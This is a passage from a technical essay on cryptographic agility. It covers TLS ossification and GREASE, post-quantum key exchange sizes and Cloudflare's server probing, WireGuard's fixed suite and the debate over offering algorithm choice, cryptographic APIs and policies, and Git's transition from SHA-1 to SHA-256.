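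The disguise leaves the cryptography unchanged, and disguised TLS 1.3 connections succeeded about as often as TLS 1.2 connections. In Chrome's test, the success rates were 98.8% for the disguised version and 98.6% for TLS 1.2. In Firefox's test, they were 98.37% and 98.42%. The July 2026 edition of the standard still includes the disguise, so a TLS 1.3 connection may begin with a session ID that doesn't match any earlier session.

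### Sending nonsense on purpose

Engineers call this process ossification. Part of a protocol is supposed to vary but in practice never does, and sooner or later someone writes software that treats it as fixed. Sullivan argues that it is unfair to blame only the people who built the faulty devices. They tested against the traffic they saw, which had looked the same for years.

David Benjamin of Google proposed GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility) as a remedy. The IETF reserved a set of codes that will never mean anything, such as 0A 0A and 1A 1A, and browsers add some of them to their lists of suites, extensions, versions and key exchanges. A correct server skips them. A faulty one fails as soon as its programmer tests it with an ordinary browser, when the mistake is still easy to fix, instead of years later when a new algorithm arrives. The TLS 1.3 standard likewise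 recommends making the fake session ID unpredictable, so that no device comes to rely on a particular value.

GREASE can only reveal faults that its meaningless values trigger. In December 2017, some printers still failed with TLS 1.3 even though they ignored unknown extensions correctly. They contained a software library that had used extension number 40 for an experiment, and the draft of TLS 1.3 used the same number for key shares (the final standard uses 51). GREASE was also designed for servers, so it does less to address faults in middleboxes.

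GREASE has nonetheless made new key exchanges easier to introduce. When Cloudflare prepared to offer a post-quantum method to origin servers in 2023, it had to consider whether an unfamiliar code in the list would cause failures. Ahmad, Valenta and Westerbaan explain in *Cloudflare now uses post-quantum cryptography to talk to your origin server* that this used to be a concern, and they credit GREASE with removing it. But the GREASE codes are only two bytes long, and the new key shares were much longer.

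### A first message too long for one packet

X25519MLKEM768 is a hybrid, so the connection stays secure if either of its two parts does. The browser sends an X25519 value and an ML-KEM public key. The server sends back its own X25519 value and a ciphertext, which it makes with the browser's ML-KEM key and from which the browser recovers a second secret. The connection's keys depend on both secrets. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility*, lists the sizes of the parts, which simply add up:

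| Key exchange | Browser's key share | Server's key share |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |

A typical network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, and addressing and delivery information takes up at least 40 of them. A 1,216-byte key share leaves about 240 bytes for the random values, the lists, the website's name and everything else in the ClientHello. That is usually too little, so the message needs a second packet.

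The TLS standard has always allowed this, but it was so rare that programmers assumed it never happened. Some set aside a buffer of, say, 1,000 bytes for the ClientHello. Others wrote servers that read from the network once and treat whatever arrives as the whole message. In October 2023, people on a mailing list for the web server nginx discussed www.paypal.cn, which failed in this way. In *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello*, Jeff recalled that the longer suite lists of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 had earlier overflowed a fixed buffer in Ironport devices and crashed them.

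Google and Cloudflare had run into the problem in a 2018 experiment with a different post-quantum method whose key shares were about as long. Connections broke for a small but significant fraction of users. Chrome's developers then contacted the makers of incompatible products one by one. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would probably have expanded its use of post-quantum key exchange five years earlier without these failures. Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users in March 2024, and more faults appeared. Versa Networks' *Chrome 124 may break SSL handshake TLS 1.3 Kyber* tells customers that connections failed at its firewalls when the pieces of a ClientHello arrived in the wrong order. Until Versa released a fix in March 2025, its workaround was to switch off the post-quantum method in the browser.

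Chrome avoided most retries by sending two key shares, one for X25519 and one for the hybrid. This was practical because the X25519 share adds only 32 bytes. Sending two shares will be harder when browsers move from one post-quantum method to another, since both shares may then exceed a thousand bytes.

### Cloudflare's probing of origin servers

Often only Cloudflare connects directly to an origin server, so it could not rely on browsers to expose faults in those servers. In 2023 it used the retry mechanism to offer the post-quantum method safely. It listed the method in its ClientHello but sent a key share only for X25519, which kept the message short. Origin servers could request the post-quantum method with a HelloRetryRequest, and those that didn't responded as before. The retry added a round trip to every post-quantum connection.

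Cloudflare also began testing what happened when it sent the long key share straight away. Fewer than 0.34% of origin servers failed to connect. To the testers' surprise, most of these received the long message and correctly asked for a retry, but then failed on the second, shorter ClientHello. Retries had been so rare that faults in the retry code had also gone unnoticed. The widely used library rustls had such a bug before version 0.21.7. In October 2025, Cloudflare said the direct method would break 0.05% of connections, which it still considered too many to use the method for everyone.

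The system that Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit announced in September 2026 chooses a key share for each domain according to test results:

1. Cloudflare makes several test connections to each origin server, separately from real traffic. Each test offers exactly one key exchange, out of X25519, P-256, P-384, P-521 and X25519MLKEM768.
2. If a domain has several origin servers, it weights their results by the traffic they receive.
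3. It picks the hybrid if the servers support it, and otherwise the fastest older method they accept.
4. It uses the new key share for a small part of the domain's traffic and watches for failures and retries. Cloudflare's *Automatic key exchange* gives the stages as 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If things get worse, the system goes back to the previous setting.
5. It repeats the tests every day, because operators change their servers.

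A wrong guess should normally add only one round trip, since the ClientHello still lists the other methods. Among the domains scanned so far, the share of connections that needed a retry fell from about 52% to 3.7%. About a third of these domains now get a post-quantum key share first, and 64% have stayed with X25519. The tests also found thousands of origin servers whose support for the post-quantum hybrid had never shown up in ordinary traffic, because they accepted the X25519 share that Cloudflare sent and didn't request another.

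Cloudflare publishes a tool that operators can use to test their own servers. Cloudflare (2026) describes three of the faults the tool reports: a server may fail when a ClientHello is split, fail after asking for a retry, or fail on an unknown key share instead of asking for a retry. The operator still has to repair the fault. Probing keeps the customer's website working until then, but it suits a company that makes billions of connections to servers it can test in advance. A browser can't test every website before its user visits, and all the major browsers send the long key share.

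### When nobody can negotiate

Some data has one author and many readers, who may read it months later, so the author can't ask each of them which algorithms they support. The internet's routing certificates are an example. The internet's networks tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a false announcement can divert traffic to the wrong network. In the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), certificate authorities certify who holds each block of addresses, and the holder signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Network operators everywhere download these certificates and statements and check the signatures.

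If one holder switched to a new signature algorithm on its own, operators without that algorithm could no longer check its statements. If an operator dropped the old algorithm early, it would lose the statements of every holder that had not yet moved. The solution, in Housley's account, is to introduce a second signature algorithm and then phase out the first. The IETF set out a procedure for this in 2013, with a series of dates that apply to everyone:

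1. Certificate authorities must be ready to issue certificates under the new algorithm.
2. They must have published all their signed objects under the new algorithm as well as the old one.
3. Everyone who checks the objects must be able to use the new algorithm.
4. Authorities may stop signing with the old algorithm, and readers may stop checking it.
5. The old algorithm is no longer valid.

The change has to start at the top of the hierarchy, because an authority can't issue usable certificates under the new algorithm until the authority above it has certified its new key. Between the second and fourth dates, every authority maintains two complete sets of objects. Readers don't need to negotiate an algorithm, because each can use whichever set its software supports.

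It also has the same weakness as a server with two certificates, because the new set adds little security until readers stop accepting the old one. An operator that stops before the fourth date risks losing valid statements, so the procedure suits the slow weakening of an algorithm much better than a sudden break.

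## Should a protocol offer a choice of algorithms at all?

Negotiation lets a new browser and an old server find an algorithm they both support, but somebody has to write, test and eventually remove every algorithm on offer. Some engineers would rather not offer a choice. Steele quotes the cryptographer Ian Grigg, who described two poles of opinion around 2009. One, which he called "agility", is that a protocol should support several algorithms so that everybody can switch to another when one fails. The other, "the one true cipher suite", is that the designers should choose a balanced set of algorithms and plan on it lasting. Grigg's own rule, which Gutmann (2018), in *WireGuard*, calls Grigg's Law, is that a system should have only one mode of operation, a secure one.

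### What each extra algorithm costs

In ImperialViolet's *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), Adam Langley of Google counted 25 ciphers and modes specified for TLS, only nine of which were in active use. Eleven dated from the 1990s, when in his view protocol designers made many mistakes, and another nine were national ciphers from South Korea and Japan. He saw a good technical reason for the remaining five. AES in CCM mode suits tiny devices because it needs only the circuit for encryption, ChaCha20-Poly1305 runs more efficiently on devices without AES hardware, and AES-GCM is best for everything else.

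A fast implementation of even one cipher takes a lot of code. Google's cryptographic library, BoringSSL, contained 27,000 lines of scripts to generate the processor instructions for AES-GCM. Each additional cipher adds code and leaves less time to review and test the rest.

Leaving an unused algorithm enabled can also harm people who never chose it. At a 2016 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Engineering at Scale and User Implications*, the cryptographer Matthew Green described the FREAK attack. It relied on "export" RSA, an obsolete option with 512-bit keys that about 30% of sites with browser-trusted certificates still supported. A bug in three supposedly independent TLS implementations let an attacker move a connection from full-strength RSA to the export version. Green also cited a 2014 proof that TLS was secure if the browser and the server supported only secure algorithms.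 The protocol's designers had assumed that one secure algorithm in common was enough. TLS 1.3 reduces this risk by signing the whole handshake, but removing the weak algorithm is still safer.

Langley accepts that a protocol must be extensible, because no design is perfect for all time. He advises designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". The joint is a single place in the protocol where new features can be added. Oiling it means exercising it constantly, for instance by defining dummy extensions every year or, as browsers now do with GREASE, by sending meaningless values. TLS also had smaller extension points inside some extensions, but when engineers later tried to use them, they often found that buggy software had made them useless. For algorithms, Langley advises offering one option, or maybe two.

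### Flaws in how algorithms fit together

Paragon Initiative Enterprises, whose PASETO tokens let the user pick only a version and a purpose, distrusts choice for a different reason. It argues that most real vulnerabilities are in the way a protocol combines algorithms, rather than in the algorithms themselves. If so, being able to swap one algorithm for another solves the rarer problem and makes the more common one worse, because there are more combinations to get right. When a flaw appears, the designers should publish a new version of the protocol with a complete set of algorithms that they have examined together.

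Its example of choice going wrong is OpenVPN, a program for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a machine's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Many commercial VPN providers unintentionally ran OpenVPN with an old cipher, Blowfish, a mistake they could not have made if they had no choice of cipher. Blowfish encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits. After about 2^32 blocks under one key, or 34 gigabytes, two encrypted blocks are likely to match, and in the usual mode a match reveals something about the data.

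Supporters of choice largely accept that the algorithms are usually not the weak point. Housley writes that in most cases the algorithm remains strong and the attack is on the way a protocol uses it. TLS, for example, originally calculated its tamper check before encrypting. That order turned out to be insecure, and a new cipher alone would probably not have helped. David McGrew of Cisco reviewed the vulnerabilities published from 2002 to 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. According to the National Academies' *Standards and Security Implications*, he found that programming errors far outnumbered flaws in algorithms or protocols. He therefore considered the ability to update software most important, and thought that moving to a new protocol version mattered more, in many ways, than replacing algorithms.

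Paragon's remedy is less convincing than its diagnosis. It argues that an attacker can't count on finding the old version of a protocol, so there may be nothing to downgrade to. But POODLE exploited SSL 3.0 when hardly anyone still used it. As long as software accepts two versions, an attacker can try to push both sides to the older one.

### What it took to replace WEP

Housley warns against too many algorithms and also against a single permanent suite. He grants that a single suite has no negotiation to attack and no algorithm settings for administrators to get wrong. But if any part of the suite fails, someone has to specify a new version, programmers have to implement it, and everyone has to install it. His example is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the only encryption in the original 1997 Wi-Fi standard.

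WEP used the cipher RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of bytes that the sender combines with the data. Two packets must never use the same stream, so WEP put a 24-bit number in front of the secret key, changed the number for each packet and sent it unencrypted. A busy network could use up all of the roughly 17 million possible numbers within hours. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of these numbers also leak parts of the secret key, so an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could calculate the whole key. Housley told the 2016 workshop that a cryptographer would have spotted WEP's flaws fairly easily, but none had cared to look because the first version's 40-bit keys were already known to be breakable. The later 128-bit version kept the flawed design.

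The Wi-Fi industry replaced WEP in two steps, because many network cards and access points had circuits for RC4 and could not run AES fast enough. WPA came first. It kept RC4 but mixed a new key for every packet, and from 2003 manufacturers could add it to much of the old equipment with a firmware update. WPA2 used AES and often needed new hardware. Its underlying standard was ready in June 2004, and WPA2 became compulsory for newly certified products in March 2006, almost five years after the attack on WEP. Housley attributes the effort partly to design details that depended on the original algorithm and partly to the wish to stay compatible with old equipment.

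Both sides can cite WEP. As Housley says, WEP had no easy way to replace its cipher, RC4, but its worst flaws were in how it used the cipher, and web servers went on using RC4 for another decade. A field naming the cipher would not have been enough, because AES generating a keystream in the same way would also have been unsafe once the 24-bit initialization vectors repeated. WEP needed a way to introduce a new packet format alongside the old one. Algorithm identifiers also don't guarantee a quick change. Housley reports that SHA-256 took more than five years to get from specification to widespread use as the successor to SHA-1, although the specifications were straightforward.

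### WireGuard's single suite

Jason Donenfeld knew this history when he designed WireGuard, a VPN protocol with a fixed suite of algorithms. A bank might use it to connect employees' laptops to its internal network. Every WireGuard connection uses X25519 for key exchange and ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption, so the two machines don't negotiate which to use. Donenfeld acknowledged in his paper on the design that if a hole were found in one of the algorithms, every endpoint would have to be updated.

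In August 2018, while Donenfeld was proposing WireGuard for the Linux kernel, another developer objected to that sentence. Bottomley (2018), in *[PATCH v1 0/3] WireGuard*, argued that the algorithms would certainly need replacing one day. The developers would then have to either release a version that couldn't connect to any existing installation or rush to add support for several versions, which would lead to bugs. He asked for WireGuard to handle two protocol versions from the start, not for a choice of ciphers. Supporting two versions would give programmers a template to follow and a test version for finding bugs.

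Donenfeld (2018) answered the same morning that the protocol was "very strictly versioned" and named four places that leave room for a successor:

- Both machines hash an identifier containing "v1" into the first step of the handshake.
- They also hash in a text that lists the algorithms.
- Each message begins with a type number, so new message types can exist beside the old ones.
- Three reserved fields are unused.

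The first two keep versions apart, since machines that hash different texts get different keys. The other two let a machine announce a new version. This met only half of Bottomley's request, because he also wanted people to run a second version. WireGuard had what Langley calls a joint, a place where the protocol can change, but nobody was using it.

WireGuard may still be able to adopt a post-quantum handshake by adding new message types. Existing WireGuard software silently drops message types it doesn't know, so a new laptop would get no reply from an old server (Spooren 2026, *Adding message type 5/6 for PQC*). If the laptop then retried with the old message type, an attacker could force it back to the old version by blocking the first attempt, as happened with browsers. Spooren's proposed extension avoids this because WireGuard administrators install each machine's public key on the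 other machine in advance. If the installed key has a post-quantum part, the software refuses old-style handshakes from the machine it belongs to. This safeguard requires no negotiation and is much like tying a JSON Web Token's key to one algorithm.

### Post-quantum protection from outside the protocol

A large quantum computer could break X25519, and attackers can record traffic now to decrypt later. WireGuard's users began protecting their traffic against this years before any new version, using an optional pre-shared key, a 256-bit secret that both machines already have. WireGuard mixes this secret into the keys for each connection, so an eavesdropper who breaks X25519 still can't calculate those keys without the pre-shared key.

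The two machines can produce this secret with any method they like. WireGuard's *Known Limitations* recommends running a post-quantum key exchange on top of WireGuard and inserting the result as the pre-shared key. *Rosenpass* (Varner, 2023) announced a separate program that does this every two minutes without changing the kernel. VPN companies built similar exchanges into their apps. According to Mullvad's *Quantum-resistant tunnels are now the default on desktop*, its 2025.2 release completed the move to quantum-resistant tunnels by default on desktop computers. The same release replaced Kyber with its successor, ML-KEM, and WireGuard did not have to change.

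These additions reached only some users. IVPN offered the protection in its own apps but not to customers who connected with a router or the standard WireGuard program, and ExpressVPN notes that most WireGuard implementations ship without post-quantum security. Spooren objects that an add-on is one more program to run, with extra network ports open to attack. A post-quantum pre-shared key also doesn't necessarily prove who is at the other end. TechRadar's *Surfshark claims a major first by bringing full post-quantum security to WireGuard* reported in October 2026 that Surfshark, another VPN company, had added ML-DSA certificates for that purpose.

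Green had predicted something like this at the 2016 workshop. He argued that if designers leave agility out of a protocol, other people will add it badly. His example was browsers retrying connections with older TLS versions. WireGuard's users did add a choice of algorithms from outside, and Mullvad's tool for this offers four key-exchange methods and still supports three obsolete ones. But they added it through the pre-shared key, an option that WireGuard's designer had provided and that can't make the connection weaker. That seems a much better outcome than the browsers' retries, and it suggests that a protocol can do without a list of ciphers if it has a general way to mix in another secret.

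### Why a new version is still hard

On 2 December 2026, amid news of AI discoveries that might affect cryptography, Donenfeld (2026) told users in *Post Quantum WireGuard, WireGuard v2, ongoing AI discoveries, and so forth* that he had begun investigating a second version of WireGuard. He gave no date and named no algorithms, and he recommended the pre-shared key in the meantime. He said it was "certainly challenging" to keep WireGuard's good properties with the current post-quantum algorithms.

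With X25519, a laptop that has the server's long-term public key can combine it with its own private key to get a shared secret before sending anything, and WireGuard's first message depends on this. With ML-KEM, a ciphertext has to pass between the machines first, so switching to it means changing the structure of the handshake.

The other difficulty is size. WireGuard sends each handshake message in a single packet, and Spooren wants to stay within 1,280 bytes, which every IPv6 network must be able to carry. His proposed first message takes 1,104 bytes, of which 800 are a key for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM. The larger ML-KEM-768, which browsers use, would bring the message to 1,488 bytes. Wiggers (2026), in *IND-CPA only KEMs*, quotes Demi Marie Obenour, who thinks it risky for a VPN to use weaker cryptography than a browser. Spooren's design also uses a second post-quantum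 method, Classic McEliece, to identify the machines. Its public keys are about 524 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for WireGuard's current ones.

So WireGuard's single suite shaped the rest of the protocol, as WEP's did, though it was a far better suite. A version number lets the designer announce a new protocol but doesn't make the protocol easy to design. Others must also wait for the designer to produce it. In *Kernel ML-KEM implementation plans* (2026), a Linux developer explained that the kernel gains a new algorithm only when some part of the kernel needs it. WireGuard was the obvious candidate for ML-KEM, but adopting it required a new protocol version, which was up to Donenfeld.

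Protocols that negotiate their algorithms adopted post-quantum key exchange sooner. Chrome has offered a post-quantum hybrid in TLS by default on desktop computers since 2024, even though long first messages caused trouble. In early 2026 Cloudflare was adding hybrid ML-KEM to its service for IPsec, an older VPN standard that negotiates its algorithms through IKEv2.

### Who can update both ends

How well a fixed suite works depends largely on who controls the machines. A messaging company writes the app on both phones and runs the server between them. Signal introduced a post-quantum key exchange in September 2023, and Apple did the same for iMessage in early 2024. Neither company had to persuade other software makers to adopt the new protocol. VPN companies that supply both the app and the server are in the same position. TechRadar's *Mullvad launches post-quantum protection for iPhones*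 reports that ExpressVPN added a Kyber-based exchange to its own protocol, Lightway.

Even these companies can't update every phone on the same day. Signal used the new exchange in new chats once both people had updated, and planned to require it only after everyone had had time to update. Until then, its software had to support both the old exchange and the new one. But a single company can see how many users still have the old app and set a date to stop accepting it.

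No one controls both the bank and the companies that make its customers' browsers, so no one can set such a date for them. If the bank accepted only a new version of TLS, it would turn away every customer with an older browser, and a browser that accepted only the new version would lose most websites. Both sides need to support the old and new versions for a long time and negotiate which one to use, with protection against downgrades. Bottomley asked for exactly this ability. Some WireGuard users control both ends of their connections, and others don't. A bank that manages all its laptops and VPN servers could move them to a second version over a few weekends, while someone whose home router connects to a provider's server has to wait for both manufacturers.

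Neither approach helps much with a device that nobody can update. McGrew argued at the workshop that for products meant to last a decade or more, a conservative choice of algorithm matters more than agility. He suggested signatures built only from hash functions, which he expected to hold up best against new attacks.

### Common ground and a remaining quarrel

Langley and Housley recommend nearly the same number of algorithms, though they are often cited on opposite sides. Langley advises one algorithm or maybe two, and Housley's ideal is two mandatory suites, with the second as a reserve. Both want experts to choose the algorithms and old ones to be removed. Housley recommends measuring which algorithms people use and dropping the others from future releases. Paragon and Donenfeld reject negotiation, but they also expect to replace their algorithms, so they number their versions. Nobody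 in this dispute defends a protocol that can't change. They disagree about whether software should include the replacement algorithm before anyone needs it.

They also disagree about whether the list should include national algorithms. ImperialViolet urges designers to resist national ciphers, because each one adds code and testing for everyone else and does nothing that AES can't. Housley told the workshop about a complaint he received as an IETF security director that Russian banks could not offer online banking, because Russian regulations required the national GOST algorithms for financial transactions and TLS did not support them. He agreed to help, partly because he thought someone would otherwise build a separate and probably flawed Russian version of TLS. His guidelines accept such algorithms but advise leaving them off by default on servers, so that an administrator has to turn them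 on where the law requires them.

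## How is software built so that an algorithm can be changed?

Adding a cipher to the TLS standard doesn't protect the bank's customers until the programs at both ends can use it. The bank also has programs that never negotiate an algorithm with another program, such as the one that encrypts customer records before saving them. The work needed to change an algorithm depends largely on how much code relies on the old one. Programmers can limit how much code does by keeping the encryption code separate from the application that calls it.

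### Two ways to encrypt a record

Suppose a programmer at the bank wants to encrypt a record with AES-GCM and tie it to the customer's number, so that nobody can swap two customers' records unnoticed. She could write:

```
nonce = random_bytes(12)
out   = new_buffer(12 + length(record) + 16)
aes_128_gcm_encrypt(key, nonce, record, customer_number, out)
```

The nonce is a value that must never repeat under the same key. The program stores its 12 bytes with the ciphertext, along with a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering. If the bank later wants XChaCha20-Poly1305, which has a 24-byte nonce, the programmer must change all three lines. Changing only the function's name would leave both the nonce and the buffer 12 bytes too short. She could instead write:

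```
cipher = authenticated_encryption(key)
out    = cipher.encrypt(record, customer_number)
```

Authenticated encryption is encryption that also detects tampering. A library for it can store the algorithm's name in the key, along with the secret bits. The library then reads the name, generates a suitable nonce and returns output of the right length, so the same calling code works with different ciphers.

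Signing code can contain even more detail. Rameshan and Messmer count six decisions in a typical call that signs a log entry with RSA, including the hash function and the length of a random value called the salt. If an application makes 200 such calls and the new algorithm differs in four details, programmers have to make roughly 800 changes. Leaving the details to a library also prevents mistakes. Rameshan and Messmer cite an analysis that traced 83% of 269 published vulnerabilities involving cryptography to misuse of cryptographic interfaces.

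### Interfaces, providers and policies

The shorter code uses an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that a library offers to other programs. The API passes each request to a provider, which Barker and colleagues define as an implementation of one or more algorithms. The provider may be software or a separate device. An administrator sets a policy on which algorithms are allowed. The bank can then change the provider or the policy without editing the application.

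Since version 3.0, OpenSSL has kept its algorithms in replaceable modules called providers. The default provider contains the algorithms in common use, while a "legacy" provider contains old ones such as RC4 and must be loaded before programs can use them. Outsiders can also write providers, as the Open Quantum Safe project did to offer post-quantum algorithms before OpenSSL had its own. But programs may still have to supply details that differ between algorithms, so adding a provider doesn't always remove the need to change their code.

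The encryption function in Google's library Tink takes only the data and an optional context, such as the customer number. Tink groups keys into keysets. All the keys in a set serve the same purpose but can belong to different algorithms, and one is the primary key. Tink encrypts with the primary key and begins the ciphertext with that key's number so it can find the right key for decryption.

To change ciphers, the bank adds a key for the new one and distributes the keyset to all its servers, but leaves the old key as primary. It makes the new key primary only once every server has the new keyset, because otherwise some servers would receive records they couldn't read. An attacker can change the key number in a ciphertext, but can only point to another key in the bank's set, and each key works with only one algorithm. This avoids the flaw in the JSON Web Token libraries, which used whichever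 algorithm the message specified.

Rameshan and Messmer compared six cryptographic interfaces, including OpenSSL, Tink and Amazon's cloud key service, as part of a method for rating an application's agility. All six require someone to name an algorithm when creating a key, and none can convert an existing key to another algorithm. The researchers consider either limitation enough to prevent an agile migration. That seems too strong for Tink. A bank may create its keys in one administrative tool and use them in hundreds of programs, and only the tool has to change when the algorithm does, although the old data still needs attention.

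Red Hat Enterprise Linux applies one cryptographic policy to a whole machine. An administrator can choose a level such as LEGACY, DEFAULT or FUTURE with a single command, and the system translates it into settings for OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and several other components. Red Hat can also tighten a level in a new release. In version 9, for example, DEFAULT stopped accepting SHA-1 signatures. But the policy may not apply to a program that includes its own cryptographic library.

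A policy like this can forbid an algorithm, but it can't supply a substitute. If the application's code specifies Triple DES and the policy forbids it, the call fails. A TLS library can switch to another cipher because the application leaves the choice to the library.

A policy can also treat encryption and decryption differently. Barker and colleagues describe one that makes Triple DES encryption fail but still permits decryption, so that people can open old files and emails. NIST's end-of-2023 deadline likewise applied to protecting data with Triple DES. Encrypting new files with Triple DES would put more data at risk, whereas decrypting an old file on the bank's own disk adds very little risk. Allowing decryption is less suitable for live connections, because a server that decrypts any Triple DES traffic it receives is still using the cipher.

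Participants in a NIST workshop asked for a common cryptographic API that would connect the existing ones and make it easier to switch algorithms. Barker and colleagues leave the work to industry, preferably a consortium that would build prototypes and stay compatible with the APIs already in wide use. Such an API will be hard to make general enough. For example, an interface modelled on Diffie-Hellman would not suit ML-KEM, because of the same difference that makes a post-quantum WireGuard hard to design.

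Barker and colleagues concede that every mechanism for replacing algorithms adds complexity, and that adding options to a library creates more chances for a vulnerability. They also note that most security analyses cover a fixed choice of algorithms and leave out the process of switching between them. The bank should therefore test the switch itself, including what happens while only half its servers have the new keyset.

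### Files and signatures that already exist

Once the new key is primary, new records are safe, but years of old ones are still encrypted with the old cipher. The bank has to decrypt each of these and encrypt it again with the new key. At one gigabyte a second, a petabyte takes about 12 days, and the backups have to be re-encrypted too. Many systems reduce the work by encrypting each file with its own small key and then encrypting that key with a master key. If only the algorithm protecting the small keys is weak, the bank can re-encrypt those keys and leave the files as they are, but it has to re-encrypt every file if the cipher used on the files is weak. Re-encryption doesn't protect copies that an attacker has already taken.

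Signed documents are harder to update because the bank can't sign again for a customer who has moved away or died. Barker and colleagues call for a mechanism to handle documents signed with the old algorithm. One established method is a timestamp, which the bank must obtain while the old signature is still trustworthy. An independent service takes a digest of the document and its signature, adds the date and signs the result with a newer algorithm. If someone later learns to forge the old signatures, the timestamp shows that this one existed before then. The bank must renew the timestamp before the newer algorithm weakens too.

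Until all this is finished, the bank must keep the old keys, as well as software that can read the old formats. It may also have to keep producing the old formats for partners whose software can't read the new ones.

### How Git is replacing SHA-1

Git, the program most software developers use to record the history of their code, has the further difficulty that its data includes digests made with the old algorithm.

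Git stores each file, each folder listing and each saved revision, called a commit, as an object. The object's name is the SHA-1 digest of its type, length and content, written as 40 hexadecimal digits. A commit contains the name of its folder listing and the name of the commit before it. If anyone alters an old file, its digest changes, and so does every later digest that depends on it. A developer who signs the latest commit therefore vouches for the entire history, but LWN notes that a project's files and history are no more secure than the hash.

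Linus Torvalds chose SHA-1 when he started Git in 2005, the year researchers found it weaker than expected. Git's programmers wrote the digest's length directly into the code, as 20 where they counted bytes and 40 where they counted digits. On 23 February 2017, the SHAttered attack produced a practical collision. Git soon switched to a hardened version of SHA-1 that isn't vulnerable to this attack. In March, GitHub (2017), the largest host of Git repositories, announced that it was blocking such collisions and planned to support Git's next hash as the work matured.

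According to Git's transition plan, the project wanted to replace SHA-1 even though the known attack had a remedy, because future attacks might not have one. In late 2018 the project chose SHA-256, after looking for a 256-bit hash that already had good implementations and would stay trustworthy for at least ten years. To prepare the code, programmers had to replace hard-coded numbers with named constants and send every hash calculation through one internal interface.

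The stored history was a bigger problem. To convert a commit, Git must replace the SHA-1 names inside it with SHA-256 names, so it first has to convert every object they refer to. The plan rejects a single changeover day. On a project as large as the Linux kernel, all the developers and servers would have to switch at once, together with tools such as bug trackers. It also rejects mixing old and new names in one history, because Git could then never drop SHA-1. Instead, each developer can convert a copy without anyone else having to act:

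- A setting in the repository names the hash function. Older versions of Git that don't recognise it stop with an error.
- A table maps each SHA-1 name to its SHA-256 name and back, so a developer can still look up a name quoted in an old email.
- When Git fetches objects from a SHA-1 server, it sorts them so that each comes after the ones it refers to, rewrites them with SHA-256 names and adds the pairs to the table. When it sends work back, it translates the names in the other direction.
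- A commit can carry two signatures, one for each version of its content. Older versions of Git can check the SHA-1 signature.

Conversion does not strengthen signatures that developers made earlier. The text they sign also doesn't include an identifier for the hash that produced the names in it. For now, the hash can be identified from the length of the names, since SHA-256 names have 64 digits. If Git ever replaces SHA-256 with another 256-bit hash, it will have to change the format of signed text, which an algorithm identifier would have avoided.

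The plan has four modes, all of which store the data with SHA-256:

| Mode | Names users can enter | Names Git displays |
|---|---|---|
| Dark launch | SHA-1 | SHA-1 |
| Early transition | Either | SHA-1 |
| Late transition | Either | SHA-256 |
| Post-transition | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |

The developers delivered the last mode first because it needs no translation. According to *Git and SHA-256* (2020), Git 2.29 fully implemented it in October 2020. GitLab (2023), another host, described SHA-256 repositories as fully usable and no longer experimental, but these repositories couldn't exchange work with SHA-1 repositories. During the planning of Git 3.0, one estimate was that translation would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 existed.

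Git 3.0 is due to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories, according to Git's list of breaking changes. Existing repositories will keep SHA-1 unless someone converts them. *Add SHA-256 by default as a breaking change* describes the patches for the new default as far smaller than expected and attributes this to good earlier decisions by other contributors.

Other companies' software is now the main obstacle to Git's move to SHA-256. In September 2026, DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon* reported that GitHub still didn't support SHA-256 repositories. GitHub has begun to prepare some of its tools, and by June it had repaired the program that downloads code for automated jobs (*Fix checkout init for SHA-256 repositories*). On 2 December, Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, covered the first preview of Git 2.98, which is the third-last release before 3.0 according to its release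 notes. SHA-256 will therefore probably become the default in 2027, ten years after SHAttered.

Chacon (2026) argues in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that switching Git's default from SHA-1 to SHA-256 will place a heavy burden on everyone for almost no practical benefit. A collision is useful only to an attacker who prepared both files, and Chacon estimates that producing one costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. Matching a file that somebody else wrote would take a second-preimage attack, which is much harder and which nobody has achieved against SHA-1.

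Chacon is probably right that the danger today is small, especially since Git's hardened SHA-1 detects known attacks. But the project could hardly repeat ten years of work in a few months, which is a reason not to wait for a worse attack. A better objection is that the new default first protects new projects, which have no history to translate, while the old and important repositories, where a forged file could do the most harm, stay on SHA-1.

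Meanwhile, implementations of SHA-1 are getting faster. Nesbitt reports that Git for Windows has added two implementations of the hardened version, one in C and one in Rust, which users can select with a setting. Git users can now replace the code that calculates SHA-1 far more easily than they can stop using SHA-1.

### Chips and start-up code

Software updates can't alter a chip's fixed circuits. This protects them from attackers, but Barker and colleagues point out that the owner has to replace the chip if its design is faulty or the algorithm has to change. That is easy with a phone's removable SIM card, but the security chip that stores private keys in a laptop is deliberately difficult to remove. Some chips, called field-programmable gate arrays, avoid this problem because their owners can reconfigure the circuits after installation. Many main processors have special instructions that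 speed up AES or SHA-256, but they can still run a new algorithm more slowly with ordinary instructions.

Embedded devices, such as the bank's card terminals, have little memory and strict timing requirements. The manufacturer often compiles only the few algorithms the device needs into its software. Many devices can't load another algorithm later, partly because of concerns about reliability and certification. The manufacturer may then have to replace the device's whole software to change one cipher, if the device accepts updates at all.

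The code that runs when a device starts can be even harder to change. In secure boot, this code checks a digital signature on the operating system before running it. The public key and the checking program are part of the start-up code, and in many devices nobody can update them. If they were easy to replace, an attacker could install his own key and start his own operating system. But if the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge signatures that these devices will accept for the rest of their lives, because a software update can't change the start-up code.

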